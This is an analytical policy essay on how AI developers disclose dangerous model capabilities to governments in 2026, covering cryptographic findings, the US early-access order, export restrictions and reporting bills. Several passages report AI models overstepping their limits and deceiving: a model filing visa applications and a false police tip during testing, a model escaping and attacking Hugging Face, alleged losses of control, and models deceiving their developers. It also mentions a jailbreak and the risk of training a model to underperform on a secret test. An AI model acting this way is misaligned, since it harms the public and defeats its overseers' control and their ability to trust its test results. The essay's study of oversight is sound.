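On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had made the discoveries "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. The companies explained in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. A software update cannot correct the mathematics, so organisations have to replace the affected methods.

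Replacements already exist in post-quantum cryptography, a set of methods designed to resist future quantum computers. These methods rely on different mathematics, which the companies said does not have the new weaknesses. The companies also said there was no immediate threat to the public.

The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government before telling the public, and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not say which algorithms are affected, how an attack would work, or whether both companies had found the same weaknesses. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

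Anthropic had been more open about less dangerous discoveries. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November the company published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, after showing the results to the government and a group of outside cryptographers. It withheld details only of weaknesses in cryptography that people already rely on.

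### How the agencies responded

The US government warned the public on 2 December, three days before the companies did. The National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. In a joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

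In its guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies commonly use. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the guidance does not describe those methods as broken. The guidance allows larger versions of some older methods as a stopgap for systems that cannot switch yet.

The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. If a spy copies a message today and learns to break its encryption in 2029, replacing the encryption in 2028 will not protect that message. The harm therefore begins before anyone can carry out the attack, and each month of delay exposes more data. A duty to notify governments only after the first successful attack would come much too late.

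The British government learned of the discovery from the Americans. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the information had arrived through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying the discovery was new and valid. He referred questions about the discoverer's identity to the NSA. Britain kept its timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, but Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines "aren't optional".

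An executive order from June 2026 gave American federal agencies until 2035 to finish switching to quantum-resistant encryption, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Those deadlines may change. On 3 December, NIST (2026), which sets civilian cryptography standards, urged organisations to speed up and called for a reassessment of how long the older methods would remain adequate. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that six other technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined them in backing the government's call.

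The warnings also caused confusion, as the government's came two days after Anthropic's lattice papers and many people could not tell whether the two were connected. Cryptocurrency prices plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. In *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), a US official assured readers that nobody was draining bank accounts and that people did not need to hoard food.

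Security experts tried to work out the missing details. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects their guesses, several of which pointed to elliptic-curve cryptography, a method that secures much of the web. According to Soghoian, the experts who knew were sworn to secrecy, and the resulting panic could push organisations into a hasty and disruptive upgrade. The companies and agencies had a reason to stay silent, since naming an algorithm would tell attackers where to look. But thousands of organisations had to replace their cryptography without knowing which parts were most urgent.

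Soghoian also questions whether the government can be trusted with such reports. The NSA protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so it may want to keep a weakness secret to exploit it. The government has a process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws, but Soghoian thinks it favors secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. In this case the NSA did give the public a vague warning. Soghoian does not claim to know whether the agency had already found the weaknesses.

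### Whether voluntary notice is enough

Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton treated the December disclosure as an example of cooperation under the White House Accord. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed this voluntary agreement on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Duball concludes from the accord that the United States will stick to self-regulation, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

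Supporters of that approach can argue that Anthropic and OpenAI reported more, and sooner, than the law would have required. The models behind the December findings were still unreleased, so the EU's Code of Practice would not yet have required their test results. A mathematical weakness that outsiders could exploit might not appear in the summaries of internal risk that California requires. The companies could also discuss the findings with officials without worrying about a fine for an incomplete form.

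The two disclosures are good evidence that voluntary notice can work when the danger is clear and defenders can fix the problem. Software makers could check and repair the flaws that Mythos found, and organisations can replace weak cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI also rely on that software and cryptography, so they benefit when others fix the problem, and neither had to abandon a product to report it.

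A company that discovers a biological capability may be in a very different position. Its evidence may be a disputed experiment with a few dozen novices, and the most effective remedy may be to delay the model or remove some of its abilities. If the company reported the result, it could then lose months of sales while its competitors carried on. Anthropic cited this kind of competitive pressure when it supported SB 53. The government might also restrict the model, as it later restricted exports of Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

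The disclosures also don't show how often developers find something dangerous and stay silent. If developers reported two serious discoveries in 2026, the public could not tell whether they had made only those two or had made ten and withheld eight. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company publicly disclosed only about a third of its losses of control during testing. That figure is only an allegation, and it concerns incidents rather than discoveries of dangerous capabilities, but it suggests that a company's public disclosures can be a poor guide to what it knows.

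Even the speed of the December notice is hard to judge. The companies say they reported "promptly", but they are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. A legal deadline would at least give the government a standard for checking those dates in private. If every developer had to report serious findings within a fixed time, silence would also be some evidence that a developer had found nothing serious, because hiding a finding would break the law and an employee or inspector could later prove it.

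A duty to notify governments might not resolve Soghoian's complaint, because reports of dangerous capabilities would usually be confidential too. Lawmakers would also have to decide when the first agency to receive a report must pass it on to other agencies, allied governments and the people who must fix the problem.

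## The 2026 US scheme for early government access to models

On 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic briefed US officials on Mythos, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release but does not require anyone to report anything. Within four weeks, however, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI had held back a launch at the government's request. Critics say developers now need official approval to release a frontier model, while the administration says the scheme is voluntary.

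### What the order provides

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and a procedure for using it. Officials also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Defense Department.

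A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public release. A developer that planned to release a model to its partners on 1 September and to the public on 15 September could give the government access from 2 August, 44 days before the public release. But the order sets no minimum, so a single day of access would also comply.

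The order says that nothing in its section on early access authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government had no veto over launches and that developers kept control of their release dates.

Another section directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to confirm software flaws, decide which are most urgent and coordinate the distribution of patches. These tasks had become the bottleneck after Mythos, so the clearinghouse would give the government some means of acting on what it learned from a new model.

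### From compute to measured capability

The 2023 order defined dangerous models by what they could do but used training compute to decide which ones companies had to report. The 2026 order doesn't mention compute.

| | 2023 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations for most models | Performance on a secret test of cyber capability |
| Dangers named | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evading human control | Cyberattacks |
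| Who can tell whether a model is covered | The developer, before training | The NSA, once there is a model to test |
| Duty to report | Yes | No |

For cyberattacks, the 2026 trigger is much closer than the 2023 threshold to the danger that worries the government. A model below the 2023 threshold could be a covered frontier model in 2026 if it could break into well-defended networks, while a much larger model that was poor at hacking would not be covered.

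The new trigger also has drawbacks. It gives no warning before training, because developers cannot run a benchmark on a model that does not exist yet. The order's benchmark also covers only one kind of danger, hacking. A model that could guide novices through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not meet the designation as the order describes it.

Officials have good reason to keep the test secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly on them and avoid designation, and a foreign government could learn which attacks the NSA fears most. But if the threshold is also secret, a developer can't find out whether the scheme covers its model without approaching the government and so disclosing something about the model.

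In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advised developers to assess their models' cyber capabilities themselves and to consider whether their staff would need security clearances, which is easier for a large company than a small one. Outsiders cannot check whether the NSA applies the same threshold to every company, or whether the threshold is low enough to catch the next model like Mythos. This matters less if the test only leads to voluntary cooperation than if a company needs a good result to release its product, because the company would then have to meet a standard it may not be allowed to read.

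Another risk, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that the scheme would gather sensitive details of the most capable models in federal computer systems and make those systems a target for attackers.

### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June, ten days after the order and before officials had designed the framework, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter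 to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Anthropic had released the newest versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, shortly before. It withdrew both from all customers because online providers cannot easily determine which users are foreign nationals.

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, particularly its provision for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. He also cited an export regulation on civilian technology that could serve foreign intelligence. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting semiconductors to China, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. But Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented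 to use export law to control who may merely use a model. When a customer abroad uses a model online, its weights stay on the company's servers and only the answers cross the border, so a court might doubt that the company has exported the model.

The government gave Anthropic no specific details of its concern. The company understood that officials believed they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). If so, the government acted on evidence of what users could make a model do, without waiting for an attack.

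Commerce eased the restrictions in late June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees, and that it committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5. This ended what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff.

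### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Observers had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models and said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch.

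The government cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI released the model on 9 July, after the public had waited 13 days. OpenAI appears to have delayed the launch in response to a request alone, as it is not known to have received an export letter or any other legal order.

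Google followed on 21 July, when it said it had made a cyber-focused model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, available to the government ahead of release.

### The unpublished framework

On 4 August officials presented the framework at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration did not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. The document was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) reviewed the scheme in *The Many Open Questions*.

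The public therefore knows the scope only from people familiar with the meeting, who told reporters that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that present national security risks. One of Nolan's sources said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The risks covered could include biological weapons, which the order's benchmark leaves out, but nobody outside the scheme can tell whether they do.

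Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, instead of early versions. Reviewers then see roughly what customers will get, including the safeguards. But the company may have found a dangerous capability months before submitting the model, and delaying the launch so late is expensive because the product is otherwise ready to sell.

During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs every use and places limits on the company's own staff. This could reduce the risks of internal use, but only during the review, and the company might already have used the model for months by then. The 30 days count back from a planned release, so a developer that never planned to share a model would have no reason to submit it.

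The framework excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told the industry they might include such models later. Early notice matters most for these models because their release is irreversible. A developer could also avoid the review by publishing a model's weights, which would be more dangerous than selling access to it.

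On the other hand, a voluntary American scheme could hardly have covered the leading Chinese open models. Joseph Hoefer of the advocacy firm Monument Advocacy said it "was never going to be the right tool" for them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Some American developers of open models also dislike the exemption, because they fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

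People on both the left and the right criticised the secrecy. Its defenders cited national security and said the document was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute conceded to Mitchell that officials might have good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw none for hiding how the programme works. This seems right, because publishing the deadlines, the agencies involved and how companies can contest decisions would not help anyone cheat on the test. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework, arguing that final agency decisions like this one are public records.

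### The argument that this is licensing

*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 29 June 2026) took the case of GPT-5.6 as evidence that Anthropic was not a special case. Adam Conner made the fullest argument that the US has such a system in August, for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He conceded that no single step creates a licensing system, but argued that there is now effectively one because the government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called it a "de facto licensing regime" and expected something "more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's rules.

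Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, thought the administration had overreacted to predictable concerns after failing to hire the experts it needed. According to PYMNTS, he told Politico that the result was an opaque, "almost vibes-based system" for approving models.

The administration can argue that the scheme is voluntary because the order disclaims any licence and sets no penalty for staying out. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, notes that officials have stressed this point and presented the scheme as a balance between American leadership in AI and growing concern about cybersecurity. Supporters can add that the restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days and that GPT-5.6 reached the public in less than two weeks. A licensing agency would normally require an application for every model, and there is no public evidence that the government does so.

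### What happens to a developer that declines

No developer is publicly known to have refused a review under the framework, so nobody has tested the administration's claim directly. Anthropic's treatment in June is weaker evidence than it looks, because the framework did not exist yet and the company believed the government was worried about a jailbreak. Conner writes that the administration is "punishing companies for not complying with its requests", but there is no public record of Anthropic having refused a request to review these models.

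A developer that declined to take part would break no rule in the order. Levi and colleagues warn that it might still find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become a trusted partner for other companies' models. WilmerHale expects procurement standards and contracts to include parts of the scheme, which would make it hard to avoid for any company that sells to the government.

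The larger risk is another export letter. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael, a senior Pentagon official and member of the task force Trump formed in October, vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate. The June letter in practice left Anthropic with no market for the two models, although it could legally have kept serving Americans.

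If a developer refused the government access to a closed model that was better at hacking than anything on the market, officials would know that the model might be dangerous but would have no test results of their own to reassure them. The refusal could therefore make an export letter more likely, even if officials had no wish to punish anyone. For this developer, the scheme is only formally voluntary. A developer whose model is well behind the leaders can probably decline without consequences.

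### How notice turns into permission

The 2023 reporting rules required companies to notify the government but gave it no power to stop a release. In 2026, companies have no federal duty to report a capability, but the government has shown that it can keep a model off the market.

A company that only has to give notice can proceed while officials read what it sent. If officials can block the release, the company has to wait for their answer, and its notice works like an application for permission. OpenAI told the government what GPT-5.6 could do, limited its launch when officials asked, and released the model widely the day after they agreed.

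Notice is more useful to a government that can also block a release. In June, officials worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned to the market, according to Forlini. If a government could only receive reports, it would have to rely on the company to hold back a model that helps people make pathogens.

But the same power gives companies more reason to avoid rigorous testing, a danger Kolt and colleagues already saw in a duty to disclose results. Companies may also be less willing to ask early whether a model is covered. The government would then learn less about the models that concern it most.

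Developers can plan for the wait under the order because government access lasts at most 30 days. An export restriction has no such limit, so Anthropic could not know on 12 June whether it would be without its best models for 18 days or for a year.

### Statutory and constitutional limits

Conner calls the June restrictions a "stark contradiction" of the order's promise not to create a licence. They are hard to reconcile with its spirit, but the promise covers only what that section of the order authorises and does not limit powers that Commerce holds under other laws. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so Anthropic could not have sued for a breach of the promise.

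The stronger legal objections concern the export statute. On 18 June the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) released a letter asking Commerce whether other developers would receive similar orders, and whether any general control would go through public comment and interagency review, as the letter said the statute requires. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that the restrictions on Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer may hold for an interim order to one company. It would be harder to defend if Commerce routinely used such orders to decide which models Americans can buy.

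A company could also invoke the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of vast economic and political importance. The company could argue that the export statute, which Congress wrote to control technology going abroad, does not clearly grant a power as large as approving new AI models for the domestic market.

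The First Amendment raises a separate problem because courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraints, which require people to get permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a licensing board must decide within a short, fixed time and that a court must be able to review the decision promptly. A secret standard with no deadline would fail that test if the test applied. The government would reply that it is controlling a tool for breaking into computers, regardless of the views in the model's output. I think this reply is fairly strong for hacking ability, but it would not protect an official who demanded changes to a model's political answers. Conner can easily imagine officials making such demands in secret, though he gives no example.

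These limits may have little effect in practice. Commerce lifted the restrictions after 18 days, which left little time for a court to rule on them. A company facing such restrictions also usually gains more from a quick settlement than from a lawsuit. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. He wants Congress to grant that power openly, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

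### The task force of October 2026

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that would coordinate federal policy on AI. Its other leaders are Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

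The task force issued its first instruction to developers five days later. Anthropic had told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website during testing, 19 in August and one in May. Police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a murder. The task force responded that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. Its full statement, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), calls this process "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation".

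The statement cites no law that creates the obligation and no penalty for ignoring it. It also covers only incidents, so a company must tell the government immediately if its model submits a false visa application, but need not do so under this instruction if it finds in testing that its model can design a pathogen. It is also unclear whether "immediately" means after the incident or after its discovery. Anthropic discovered the incidents that prompted the statement in late September, weeks or months after they happened.

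The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, starting a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. It commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

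Clayton may leave much of the work to the companies. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, predicts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that the six signatories of the White House accord will form a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. This body would set safety specifications and incident-response standards, and the task force would consider whether the government needs further powers over it.

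Michael's assignment is to build a reporting system for the companies that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Of these, jailbreaks are the closest to a capability, since a company's own testers can find one before anybody misuses it. If the system requires companies to report those findings, it will cover some dangers before they cause harm. But it would still miss a dangerous ability in an unreleased model that has no safeguards to break.

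## Proposals to make the discovery of a dangerous capability reportable

The White House task force's instruction of October 2026 covers only incidents, so no federal rule requires companies to report dangerous capabilities they find in testing. Several proposals would require such reports. The most detailed dates from 2024, and a bill written in June 2026 would make much of it law.

### Dual-use capability reports

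*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that anyone with evidence of a dangerous ability in an AI model should be able to send the US government a "dual-use capability report". Developers would be legally required to send one, while outside researchers could do so voluntarily. The proposal draws on interviews with 66 experts and on coordinated disclosure, a cybersecurity practice in which a researcher who finds a flaw in software tells its maker privately, so that the maker can fix it before attackers hear about it.

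Whoever discovers a dangerous capability (the "finder"), such as the developer, a testing company or an academic, would report it to a single government office (the "coordinator"). The coordinator would receive every report, judge how serious it is and forward it to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can reduce the danger.

The report would describe all the dangerous-capability tests run on the model and their results, the developer's safeguards, and the compute used in training. It would leave out the model's design, training data and training methods, which competitors might try to steal. The process would stay private at first, because defenders have time to prepare only while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it.

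In one of the paper's invented examples, a developer tests a model partway through training and finds that it can break into infrastructure systems on its own. The developer tells the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA, the lead agency for cyber threats. CISA verifies the result and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer tightens its security and prepares restrictions on the model's use. Federal agencies and the developer then use the model to find and patch flaws in infrastructure. A year later, a hostile state attacks with a similar model and achieves little.

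O'Brien and colleagues gave no deadlines for these steps but recommended that Congress set some for developers. As precedents from cybersecurity, they cited a 2022 law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report an incident and guidelines that give federal agencies one hour. Both time limits start when somebody discovers an incident, which is easier to date than a capability.

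The Mythos case began much like this example, but CISA waited two months for full access, which made it hard for the agency to verify Anthropic's results or use the model for defence.

Reports of other dangers would go to other agencies. The paper tentatively suggests the health department for biological weapons, the Department of Homeland Security for chemical weapons and the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear ones. No existing agency is an obvious choice to handle a model that can copy itself to other computers, so the coordinator would do that itself.

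### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers to report the discovery of dangerous capabilities, as well as incidents, to the Secretary of Commerce, who would act as the coordinator.

The duty applies only to "covered" models. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to issue regulations that set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The bill contains no compute figure. The Secretary would have to give particular weight to whether a model can do the dangerous activities the bill lists, and so could cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which the 2023 order did not cover.

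If Commerce designated models one at a time, a new model would fall outside the duty until officials had heard of it and designated it, and its developer would not legally have to report the first dangerous test result. Commerce could avoid this by designating a whole class in advance, such as every new model from a developer that already has a covered one. The wording seems to allow this but does not require it.

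A company that modifies someone else's covered model must also report if the Secretary determines that the change makes the model meet a threshold. The European rule instead depends on how much compute the modification uses.

### What a developer would have to report

A developer would have seven days to report from the date it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. Three of the reportable activities are capabilities:

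- an ability that could "materially enable or accelerate" cyberattacks on important software, infrastructure or industrial systems
- evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially accelerate or automate AI research
- an ability that could materially help people to develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, by giving uplift to those who could not otherwise do so

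The cyber and weapons triggers apply only if the ability could pose serious risks to national security or public safety. The automated research trigger applies only if the developer knows or reasonably believes that the consequences could be serious.

The word "unprompted" could make the trigger for AI research almost useless, because models that do research usually do it when somebody tells them to. Read literally, the clause would cover a model that starts improving AI systems without being asked, but not one that does the work of 100 engineers on request. Moran may have meant to exclude abilities that testers bring out only with great effort, but the clause doesn't make that clear.

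The bill also covers attempts by a model to deceive its developer or escape human control, and thefts of model weights, including attempts with a credible chance of success. The Secretary could add capabilities or incidents by regulation.

Under another clause, a developer would have to report a listed incident or harm that did not happen if it was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk, and was avoided only for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards. Suppose a user gets past a model's refusals and obtains working instructions for a nerve agent, but lacks the skill to follow them. The developer would have to report the case because its safeguards did not prevent the attack. If a filter had blocked the instructions, this clause would not apply, although the model's ability to write them might still be reportable as a capability. The clause would be an unusual example of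 a binding duty to report near misses.

### Reports, notice to Congress and protection for the company

Each report must describe the capability or event, its implications for national security or public safety, and when the developer discovered it. A developer that doesn't yet have all the facts can file what it knows and add to it later. The Secretary must require faster reports for imminent or ongoing risks of serious harm, but the bill does not specify how much faster.

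The Secretary would then inform ten members of Congress: the four party leaders and the chairs of six committees, including the two intelligence committees. The deadline would be 48 hours for an imminent or ongoing risk and 30 days for other reports. However, probably because of a drafting mistake, a cross-reference in the 30-day clause appears to point only to supplemental reports. If the clause is read literally, Congress might not hear about an ordinary first report until the developer added to it.

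Reports would be exempt from federal, state and local public-records laws. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action against it. These protections address Kolt and colleagues' concern that companies will be less candid if their reports can hurt them.

There are three exceptions. Federal agencies can use a report to respond to or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. Commerce can use it to enforce the reporting duty itself. And a company remains liable for anything that others can prove from independent information.

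The exception for preventing risk is hard to reconcile with the ban on using reports to regulate. If a developer reported a weapons capability and Commerce responded with an export letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June 2026, the developer would argue that the government was using the report to regulate it. The government would argue that it was preventing a risk. A company that expected the government to win would have a reason to interpret "materially" narrowly.

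Moran would let Commerce demand records, issue subpoenas, take testimony under oath and require a company to hand over omitted material. After offering a hearing, Commerce could impose a civil penalty of up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. It could also share reports with other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement. California's law leaves unclear whether its summaries of internal risk can be shared in this way.

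### A weapons result on day 0

Suppose a developer called Halden has a covered model that it uses internally and plans to release on day 60. On day 0, Halden finishes an experiment on biological weapons in which the model improves novices' performance on a laboratory procedure by 30 percentage points.

If Halden's staff reasonably believe that this uplift could pose a serious risk, Halden must report it by day 7. Commerce could forward the report at once to the health department, which would then have at least 53 days to prepare before the release. If the 30-day rule covers first reports, the congressional leaders would hear about it by day 37.

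Halden might instead suspect a fluke, repeat the experiment and get the same result on day 25. It could then file on day 32, claiming that it had formed no belief until day 25. Commerce could subpoena Halden's internal messages. If they showed that the staff had been convinced since day 0, the report would be 25 days late and the maximum penalty would be $50 million. If the staff had honestly doubted the first result, Halden would probably have met the deadline. The provision for incomplete reports gives Halden less reason to wait, because the company could have reported the first result and noted its doubts.

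Halden could also add strong safeguards on day 5 and argue that the model can no longer give anyone uplift. The 2023 order and the EU's guidelines prevent developers from using safeguards to avoid coverage. Moran's bill does not address the question, so Commerce would have to settle it by regulation.

Even after a prompt report, Commerce would have no new power to delay the release. It would have to use another law or persuade Halden to wait.

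### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) would let the Commerce Secretary stop a release but would not require a prompt report of a result like Halden's. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would administer it.

The bill covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Their duties increase with their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

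| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Report incidents; publish a report with each new model |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework, hire an auditor each year, register with Commerce and summarise internal risk every three months |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed organisation to assess the company's safety continuously |

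The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Yet the Under Secretary must consider, among other factors, improvements in algorithms, which let developers reach the same ability with less compute and are therefore a reason to lower the threshold.

The bill requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. Such an incident can be unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, or a model's deception of its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Only the second requires harm. California excused OpenAI from reporting the attack on Hugging Face, but the escape would probably have counted as a loss of control under this bill, which does not define that term.

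All four are events, however. In Halden's experiment, nobody stole the weights or was harmed, and the model did not escape or deceive the company, so Halden would not have to file an incident report.

Obernolte's 72-hour deadline is nevertheless better drafted than Moran's seven-day one. It runs from when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so having the evidence is enough to start it. Under Moran's wording, a developer that has the evidence but draws no conclusion from it can argue that it had no such belief. Congress could use Obernolte's wording for capabilities.

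Halden's result would reach the government by slower routes. The company would have to include its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report it publishes on day 60. It could redact the public version, but would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, which California does not require. If Halden is a large developer, it might also mention the result in its next quarterly summary, but that summary covers risks from internal use, which Halden could rate as low.

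The bill comes closest to a capability trigger in its rules for very large developers. The organisation that assesses such a company must report to the government within seven days of determining, for example because of "emergent model capabilities", that the company no longer controls catastrophic risk well enough. If the assessor considered the safeguards adequate, it would not have to file this report, however dangerous the capability.

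### Emergency orders and state laws

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines "catastrophic" much as California does, with the same thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The risk must be present or impending, so a test result could justify an order before an attack occurs.

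A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must then decide within 30 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding. A violation could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

These limits address one complaint about the open-ended restrictions that Commerce put on Anthropic. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to justify an export letter on other grounds, such as foreign intelligence.

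The Secretary can use this power only against dangers that somebody brings to the Secretary's attention. Assessors must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only very large developers have assessors. If Halden were smaller, the Secretary could lawfully stop its model on day 1 but might not learn of the experiment until day 60.

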